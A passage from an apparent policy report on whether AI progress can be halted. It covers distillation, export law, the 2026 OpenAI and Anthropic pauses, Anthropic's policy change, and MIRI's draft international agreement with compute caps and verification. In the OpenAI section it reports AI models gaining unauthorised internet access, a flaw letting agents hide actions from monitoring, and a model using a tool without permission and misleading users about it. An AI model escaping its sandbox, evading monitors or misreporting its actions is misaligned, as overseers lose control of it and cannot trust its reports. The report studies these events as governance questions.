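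The US government has more power over foreign developers, because it can restrict their access to chips, but it has little direct control over distillation. The three main recommendations in the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory on distillation are all for US companies. Sanctions can punish a company afterwards, but they don't remove what its model has learned.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment before some public-facing services launch. They exempt research and development that companies do not offer to the public. Officials can also pressure domestic companies informally, so the written rules probably understate what the government could stop inside China.

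The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission explicit power over general-purpose models on the EU market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the Act's threshold for systemic risk, which a model is presumed to meet at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

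The EU AI Act regulates models and systems, not training methods, and it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If the Commission ordered Google to withdraw a Gemini model from Europe, Google could still use AlphaEvolve's tile-size rule to train the next one and sell that model elsewhere. The Commission can require documents that describe how a developer trained a model, but it cannot forbid other developers from using the method. It could order a developer to take down the official download of an open-weight model, but that would not delete the copies people already have.

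### Why the law rarely reaches ideas

The US government uses export controls to keep sensitive technology from other countries. The controls cover technical information as well as goods, and sharing controlled information with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. But the Export Administration Regulations exclude published information, meaning information that the public can get and is free to pass on. This includes papers on open websites. The regulations also exclude most fundamental research intended for publication.

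The US government can require a licence for an unpublished training method, but it generally loses that power once the developer publishes the method. A January 2025 rule on AI models followed the same principle. It would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it exempted published weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

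Congress could narrow these exclusions, but doing so would raise free speech problems under the First Amendment. In the best-known test, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed an export licence to publish an encryption method called Snuffle and its source code.

In 1996 a federal district judge ruled that source code is speech, and then that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication. A panel of the regional federal appeals court agreed in 1999 by two votes to one. The court withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the question.

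The *Bernstein* rulings therefore carry less legal weight than people often suggest. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, and that ruling still stands. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech and still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

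These cases protect a mathematical description of Muon better than they protect a file of weights. The panel in *Bernstein* stressed that programmers read and write source code to exchange ideas, and said that it was not deciding the status of all software. Nobody can read a trillion parameters that way, so a government would probably have a stronger case for stopping the publication of weights than for stopping a paper, but no US appeals court has decided the question.

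A ban that holds against one publisher can still fail if other people know the secret. In March 1979 a judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case that September because a newspaper had printed a letter containing similar information, worked out from public material.

### Powers and gaps

| Actor | A training run | Release of a method or weights | Distillation | A copy already made | An idea already known |
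|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's managers | Their own | Their own | Through accounts they control | On their own servers | Its use in their own models |
| Code and model hosts | No | On their own site | No | On their own site | No |
| Cloud providers | On chips they rent out | On their own servers | Through access they resell | On their own servers | No |
| Chip suppliers | Future runs, by refusing sales | No | No | No | No |
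| US government | Foreign runs, by restricting chips; no licensing at home | Unpublished technology, by export licence | By sanctions, afterwards | Through people a court can reach | No |
| Chinese government | At domestic companies, by pressure | Public services at home | At domestic companies, by pressure | On domestic sites | No |
| European Union | No | Models on the EU market | No specific power | Official downloads in the EU | No |

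Staff moves and independent rediscovery are hard to stop. A court can punish someone for using a stolen trade secret, but it cannot remove the idea from circulation, and independent discovery is lawful. Those who could stop an improvement from spreading have the most power before its release and almost none afterwards.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

A developer's managers can stop their own training runs without anyone else's permission, and OpenAI's managers did so twice in 2026. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reports that they stopped some training for two weeks in August after finding security risks in the upcoming Astra model. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (2026), describes the halted work as reinforcement learning for deployment and says the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

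OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the pause lasted 11 days and covered both reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models. By stopping both, OpenAI interrupted its in-house loop of self-improvement, in which its best models help with research.

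While training was paused, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a separate pilot review earlier in the year, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes.

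OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that the model had tried to use a tool or service without permission and was more likely to mislead users about what it had done.

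Rivals kept releasing models throughout. The September dates below for Anthropic and Google come from 9to5Mac, Reuters and 9to5Google, and the November dates come from TecAdmin.

| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| August | Pauses some training for two weeks | |
| 1 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 20 September | Pauses training of its most capable models | |
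| 22 September | Releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28–29 September | News that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra; releases GPT-6.1 Sol | |
| 30 September | | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon |
| 1 October | Resumes training | |
| 9 November | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 10–18 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 November) | Google releases Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon; Alibaba releases Qwen4-Max |
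| 30 November | | Anthropic announces that it has delayed its next model |

A pause in training doesn't stop a company from releasing models it has already finished. OpenAI released three new models during the 11-day pause, according to its release list, and advertised one of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price.

Shelving a model does not stop the research behind it. Origo reports that OpenAI may use the base of the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for further training, which could produce later models. GPT-6.2 Astra appeared seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI says the new model outperforms GPT-6 Astra in several tests at a much lower cost per task, according to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). If GPT-6.2 Astra was built from the shelved model, the cancellation permanently kept one version from the public but delayed the underlying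 improvements by only a few weeks.

The rivals' releases show that OpenAI's decisions did not bind anyone else. They provide little evidence about whether the pauses slowed the rivals' research, because Anthropic and Google must already have trained most of their September releases when OpenAI stopped, and customers could still buy access to OpenAI's existing models throughout.

### Anthropic's delay

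At the end of November, Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

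Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up restricted computing clusters, partly to protect its algorithmic secrets. A halt like this can therefore slow the spread of methods, because the developer produces fewer of them for a while and makes the existing ones harder to steal.

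Giving up six weeks would halve the lead of a company three months ahead of its closest rival. According to Mathur's summary, Amodei puts the gap between leading US developers at a few months and the gap between US and Chinese models at six to 12 months.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November, and they rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that shareholders would tolerate a long halt, because the delay was short and the rise may have been caused by rumours of an encryption breakthrough at the company, which had spread over the same weekend.

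Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop the next one. If a hypothetical company took six months to build each model and immediately used it to help develop the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 8%. A 90-day wait, the upper end of what Amodei wants the law to require, would lengthen it by about half. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers could do other work during the wait.

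### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment when it took effect on 24 February 2026, nine months before this delay.

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause is a collective action problem, in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others do. The risk to society comes from all developers together, so if one company stops while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The company that stopped can also no longer do safety research on leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic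 ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* repeats the remark.

Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the change:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not establish that it was high. Slower laboratory trials ended after more powerful models had already come out.
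- The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so a company that crossed a threshold could not expect the government to make its rivals adopt the same safeguards.
- Some of the strongest safeguards were beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND considers its highest level of security for model weights impossible at present, and thinks it will probably require help from the national security community.

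The old pledge also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, give this as part of the company's case for the change. They are governance researchers who disliked the change at first but came to accept most of the reasoning.

The pledge always had an exception, though people often describe it as unconditional. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for catastrophe. The second widened the exception to cover any rival about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that this exception was in a footnote, and that Anthropic did not correct people who thought the promise was binding.

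Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the wrong impression. A critic replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The critic's recollection can't establish what the company intended, but it helps explain why some people now trust Anthropic's other promises less.

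What remains is a narrower promise, which concerns models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. The company will delay such a model in two cases:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and will delay as long as that takes, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
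- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Leading companies are a few months apart, so Anthropic may never have clear evidence for the first case. The second case doesn't apply if even one competitor has weak safeguards. So these promises are least likely to apply when many developers are at similar stages and some are careless, which is also when the risk to society may be greatest.

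In April Anthropic added to its policy that it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances. The November delay fits that wording, though none of the published scenarios obviously required it. The delay is evidence that a company can pause briefly without having promised to, but not that it would accept a pause long enough to lose its lead.

Williams and Freund worry mainly that, without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also argue that if a company stopped because it had promised to, others would have a credible sign of danger, and governments might act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable would attract less attention if the company continued anyway. Finally, they argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation that binds everyone. Amodei's November proposals partly address their criticisms.

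### When one publisher is enough

Holding back a finding raises a similar problem, because a single developer can make it public. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

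A finding can be published when publication does more harm than good, even if no developer is malicious. Suppose each developer estimates the net benefit of publication, with some random error, and publishes if the estimate is positive. The finding is then published if the highest estimate is positive, and the highest estimate is likely to be higher when more developers make one.

If each of n developers has a probability p of publishing, and their decisions are independent, the probability that at least one publishes is

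P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly releasing a finding, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

| Developers | 10% chance each | 1% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |

To bring the group's risk of revealing the secret down to 10%, each of the ten developers would need to keep its own risk to about 1%. The risk also grows over time. If each developer has a 10% chance of revealing the secret each year, the probability that all ten keep it for three years is only 4%.

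The 65% figure assumes that developers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful. They read the same papers, hire from each other and face some of the same laws, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If all ten always reached the same decision, the chance would stay at 10%. If their errors followed a bell curve, with half of the variance common to all ten, the chance would be about 40%. It could exceed 65% if developers deliberately did the opposite of their rivals.

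The assumption of equal chances is also unrealistic. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu routinely publish methods and weights. If one such company has the finding and publishes it, the other nine can't stop it from spreading by withholding it. Publication policies can change, though. Alibaba has published many Qwen models but offers Qwen4-Max only through an API.

The formula gives the probability of publication, whether or not publication is harmful. If a finding would do more good than harm, having many potential publishers helps, because one will probably share it even if the others are too cautious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people who could act alone should give weight to the judgement of the others, for example by discussing the decision first or following the majority. Competing companies would need a reason to do this, since the one that publishes may gain customers or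 recruits.

The same calculation applies to voluntary halts. If each of ten developers independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all ten comply is only about 35%.

### Does the field need its leaders?

When Anthropic justified dropping the pledge, it assumed that its rivals would carry on without it. But followers learn from a leader's products, answers and published results, so a leader that halts might slow them too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly agrees, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still considers a general stop infeasible and undesirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it and believes that companies can build it safely.

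Competitors released models similar to OpenAI's o1 only after they had seen it, which supports the idea that followers depend on leaders' releases. If OpenAI had kept o1 in-house for another year, DeepSeek's R1 might have come much later. This is only one case, though, and DeepSeek already had some of what it needed to build R1.

Distillation is another reason to expect a slowdown. The US agencies say it significantly shortens Chinese companies' development times, although their advisory's summary gives no figure. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was reportedly delayed after US companies tightened their safeguards, which is weak evidence for the same view.

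A leader's halt would affect followers only after some time. If the leader stops training but keeps selling its current model, a follower four months behind can question and imitate that better model for four months, until it catches up. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's planned delay are all shorter than four months, so the steady flow of releases in the autumn of 2026 is not good evidence against the argument. The leader could also withdraw its current model, which would affect followers at once but cost the leader most of its revenue.

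When the leading developer halts, its lead over the next developer matters more than the length of the halt. If the leader is three months ahead and stops for a year, the best available model stays the same for about three months. The runner-up then releases a better one, and other developers learn from that instead. If all the leading US companies stopped, Amodei's figures imply that Chinese developers would catch up in six to 12 months, and the best available model would stay the same until then. After that, progress would depend on how well Chinese developers could advance without a leader to learn from.

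Burtsev's model of the whole field makes the disagreement more precise. In the earlier example with ten identical developers, one developer's exit lowered the field's eigenvalue only from 1.4 to 1.3, so gains continued to compound. Now suppose, again with invented figures, that one developer leads the others:

- One unit of improvement at any developer leads to another 0.5 units in-house.
- One unit at the leader also leads to 0.3 units at each of the nine followers.
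- One unit at a follower leads to only 0.05 units at each of the nine other developers.

The eigenvalue is then about 1.12. If the leader stops and nobody replaces it, the eigenvalue for the remaining nine is 0.5 + 8 × 0.05 = 0.9, which is below one, so a single company's decision would end the compounding. But if the runner-up takes over and teaches the others as much as the old leader did, the eigenvalue is about 1.06, and gains keep compounding. Whether a halt at one company matters therefore depends on how unequal the transfers are and how easily another company can take its place, and nobody has measured either.

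Some evidence suggests that replacement is easy. Moonshot switched to other US companies' models when Claude's answers became harder to get, and Muon came from a public contest rather than a leading company. Research agents may weaken the dependence further if they can find improvements without reading new work, as Claude Fable 5 did in Prime Intellect's offline test.

The claim that followers need leaders would be wrong if the leaders halted for longer than the followers' lag and the followers then passed the leaders' last models without slowing down. The claim would also be weaker if a follower, with no product to imitate, were the first to develop a capability as new as o1's reasoning. It would gain support if followers caught up and then slowed sharply, provided a chip shortage could not explain the slowdown. That explanation would be hard to rule out because the November licensing rule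 restricts chips for the same Chinese companies.

A small slowdown would also be hard to detect, because the uncertainty in one model's score can shift its measured lag by months. A convincing test would need a halt of at least a year and several models from each follower. No leading developer has stopped for anywhere near that long.

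## What an agreement to halt the field would need

A halt of a year or more would also have to bind the leading developer's rivals, or they could use the time to overtake it. The most detailed draft of such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff think that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to stop progress in general-purpose AI until people can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep building specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

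Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### A coalition led by the United States and China

The two countries would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, so each has a veto. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would update the definitions, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules. Other countries could join the agreement but would vote only if the Council admitted them as members. Their main incentive to join would be access to AI chips and chip-making equipment, which countries in the agreement would stop selling to anyone outside it.

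A coalition of this kind would address the problem of developers switching to another supplier when one restricts distillation. When Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder, Moonshot switched to Google's and Meta's models. A rule that covered all four companies, and Moonshot itself, would leave developers fewer other models to distill.

Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, but they think leaders would act if they understood the danger. They cite a survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most respondents put the chance lower, so leaders who consult experts will hear both views.

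MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes a gradual route. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips at home. Later they would warn each other of major training runs and test inspection methods together, before finally adopting binding limits.

### Limits on training

The draft sets limits by the number of operations in a training run.

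| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written consent from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

The ceiling is below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used to train V3, and far below the compute of a frontier run. A developer that learned a rival's secret method could no longer use it in a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the size in this report's first example, and scale-dependent improvements would lose much of their value.

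Distillation would mostly escape these limits. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 30 billion parameters on a million reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens each would take 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ = 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a fifth of the monitoring threshold.

Developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running those with public weights. The ban on large amounts of further training is meant to keep people from improving these models much.

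### Why a fixed limit weakens

Effective compute is A × C, and a training limit caps only C. If methods become g times as efficient each year, a run at the 10²⁴ ceiling has an effective compute of 10²⁴ × gᵗ after t years. To keep effective compute constant, the coalition would have to lower the ceiling to 10²⁴ / gᵗ. The table uses the common estimate of g = 3.

| Years | Effective compute at a fixed ceiling | Ceiling that would cancel the gain |
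|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |

By the fourth year, a legal run would achieve more than a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP does with the original methods. If methods improved tenfold a year, legal runs would pass that level in two years. To prevent this, the coalition would have to ban almost every run that it now plans only to monitor. But these rates come from a period when developers were free to experiment on large clusters. Progress at a small, capped scale could be slower, and the agreement is meant to slow it further.

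An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), has the same ceiling. It would ban systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. It defines algorithmic improvement and treats better methods as a reason to revise these limits rather than to restrict research. Member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to make the revisions, and a new international agency would eventually take over the task.

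Under MIRI's draft, the head of the Technical Body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a fixed limit weakens by about 10% in a month and by a factor of three between annual meetings. Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it makes the limits hard to relax, but it also makes them hard to tighten, since either the United States or China could let an emergency change lapse by withholding approval.

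The Technical Body would learn about new methods partly by testing models from monitored runs. If models trained with the same compute kept getting better, the limits would need to fall. These tests would miss any improvement that nobody had yet used in a declared run.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. An agreement also cannot keep lowering its limits forever, because they would eventually cover ordinary computers.

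### Tracking the chips

Members would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to bring it into a monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues think governments could use size, power use and sales records to find clusters of 100,000 chips easily, and probably clusters of 10,000 too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be hard to find. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

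Inspectors would then check what the chips do. They could measure power and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require connections between chips to be slow enough that the chips can run a finished model but not train a large one.

The 16-chip limit fits the training limits, since 16 H100s running at a realistic but optimistic speed would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Tracking therefore restricts what people can do at scale with an improvement, however they obtained it. It doesn't stop them from reading a paper, copying code or hiring someone who knows the method.

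Continued chip production would make the agreement harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. The follower learns less as the gap closes, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. But if compute keeps growing during the pause, a secret project can reach the frontier sooner, which leaves others less time to respond. In one example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both sides until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if the cost of monitoring is halved.

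This estimate of months depends on one model's assumptions, but it is far shorter than the decades MIRI has in mind. MIRI's draft would let the Council limit yearly chip production, which should lengthen the period Gan estimates.

### Which discoveries would compute limits have prevented?

Researchers need chips for experiments, so limiting compute might also slow the discovery of new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this idea on past discoveries. Barnett works at MIRI and wrote the agreement with three others.

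He listed 36 improvements to pre-training that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each, he added up the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and noted the total speed of the chips. The original transformer paper, for example, used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips, about as much as it takes to train one 24-layer nanochat model today. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers can check without training a whole model, though some needed hundreds of chips.

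Barnett concludes that a cap at GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of the improvements, as would a cap at eight H100s. Readers can use his published list to count how many improvements other caps would have ruled out, but it gives chip speeds for only 23 of the 36 improvements.

| Cap | Improvements still possible |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18 of 36 (50%) |
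| 10²² FLOP | 24 of 36 (67%) |
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 36 of 36 (100%) |
| 1 H100 | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| 8 H100s | 13 of 23 (57%) |
| 16 H100s | 15 of 23 (65%) |

MIRI's training limits would therefore have stopped none of these 36 discoveries, and researchers could have made two-thirds of them without reporting any runs. The limits are looser than they appear in the table, because they apply to each run, whereas Barnett adds up all the runs in a paper.

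The study leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, which may have used much more compute than the published work. It also weights every improvement equally and covers only open models. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully or run fewer chips for longer.

The compute used to develop each new improvement also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical improvement in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, so a cap would prevent more of them. But a cap could also push researchers towards improvements that take little compute to find and work on small systems, which cause enforcers the most trouble. Barnett thinks compute caps would need support from other measures, such as laws.

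### Restrictions on research

MIRI's draft therefore restricts some research directly:

- training methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- ways of training models on scattered machines outside monitored facilities
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

A Research Controls division of the Technical Body, with a representative from each member country, would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. It could revise these decisions as the field changed, but either Council member could veto a revision. Each country would have its own agency to advise researchers and punish violations. Someone who made a banned discovery by accident would report it through a secure channel.

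Members would also have to prevent people from funding, teaching, publishing or otherwise sharing banned research. In principle, this would block more routes of spread than any other part of the agreement. It would cover papers and shared code, and an engineer who changed jobs could not lawfully pass on a banned method. Even independent rediscovery, which trade secret law allows, would be illegal. The ban could not remove what is already public, such as Muon or the logs that Prime Intellect's agents left online.

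It is hard to say where the ban should begin. A change that makes training 1% cheaper is small, but 110 such changes would make it three times as efficient if their effects multiplied. Most of the improvements that AI agents have found so far are small, so a rule applied to each one separately could miss most of them.

Losing open science would be a serious drawback. Public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun could not continue in their present form. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without restrictions the halt would fail, whether because of steady progress, one large jump or a new kind of AI that needs few chips. They want to keep the ban narrow and exempt work on particular applications, such as medicine or materials. That boundary could be hard to maintain, since the transformer began as a method for machine translation. In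 the United States, a ban on publication would also face the free speech problems described earlier.

### How inspectors would look for banned research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures. They have to work against secret government projects, known companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and small groups of academics.

**Interviews** are feasible if few people can do the research. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of all the relevant people. Inspectors would ask them what they have worked on since the ban, perhaps with an official from their own country present. Governments would also keep track of where they work. Some researchers would lie, and polygraphs are not reliable enough to catch them.

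**Whistleblowers** could report violations anonymously, and members would offer them and their families asylum. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model for rewards. It gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft omits rewards because they might look like paying citizens to betray their country.

Intelligence agencies would look for secret projects by intercepting messages and tracking hiring and chip rentals. Any member could then ask to have a suspicious site inspected, and the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection without the host's consent, but none has ever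 done so.

**Lists of approved methods** would apply to training runs above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors would compare each run's code with the list, and an unlisted method would suggest that someone had done banned research. A secret laboratory that found a better optimizer on a few hidden chips could not use it in a large declared data centre without showing it to the inspectors. Scher considers this check especially valuable. An AI system could read the code and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would have to be sure that nobody could fool it. Improvements in data would be harder to spot than a new algorithm.

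Scher expects much of the reduction in research to come from the law itself, because most researchers and investors would avoid committing a crime. His informal guess, which he calls speculative, is that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Sceptics can reasonably object that nobody can verify a ban on thinking, and Scher himself is unsure how easy verification would be.

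### When agents run small experiments

Interviews and whistleblowers are useful only if people do the research. Scher points out that once AI systems can do most of it, a secret project needs chips but hardly any experts. The few chips used in Barnett's cheaper cases are almost impossible to detect, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification.

The agents described earlier in this report already work at this scale. The speedrun and nanochat both use eight H100s, half the number the draft lets anyone keep without monitoring. Prime Intellect's agents used about 14,000 chip-hours in their first contest, which 16 chips could supply in a little over five weeks. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a compressed version of a published trillion-parameter model. The owner of 16 chips could therefore run a capable agent on half of them and its experiments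 on the other half, with no employees to interview.

When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they did not think existing models could contribute much to such research. A year later, Claude Fable 5's result in Prime Intellect's offline test made that assumption doubtful. Scher and colleagues had warned that if governments waited until AI could do AI research, they would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

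Scher suggests several ways to do this. Software could check all the work that models do on monitored chips, or the chips could run only approved models. Developers could also make new models worse at research, for instance by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. But nobody can reliably prove that a model lacks an ability, and none of these measures would affect an open model that someone has already downloaded to unmonitored chips.

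A secret project of this size still could not properly test improvements that depend on scale, or use a new method in a large monitored run without risking discovery. These limits would hold back the most capable models as long as those models needed large clusters, but each improvement the project found would reduce the number of chips it needed.

Inspectors could record everything an AI agent does on a declared computer, which would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a researcher the same way.

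### Countries that stay outside

The coalition would refuse to sell AI chips to non-members and could add sanctions and visa bans. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The attackers would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and why, and stop once the threat ended. The same measures could apply to a member that broke the rules. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

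Without chips, a non-member could make little use of frontier methods, whether it copied them or found them independently. It could still read old papers, hire researchers and run downloaded models on the chips it already had.

The threat of force could start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that a state which believed its survival was at stake might attack anyway, and that written conditions for using force would make its actions more predictable. They cite the Israeli and US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedent. But evidence about AI research is likely to be more ambiguous than evidence about a uranium plant. If a few racks of chips are enough to do the research, a government could easily miss a banned project or attack a harmless one. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but it needs consensus, so the United States and China could each block a ruling against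 itself.

The agreement would also give governments more power over their citizens, and two governments would hold a veto over the whole technology. Scher warns that officials could misuse some of the measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might put unrivalled power in the hands of one to ten people. How convincing this is depends on how soon one expects such a system, because the surveillance would begin at once.

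### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

Scientists have tried before to withhold ideas they considered dangerous. In January 1939 German chemists reported that they had split the uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and suggested that physicists keep such results from Germany.

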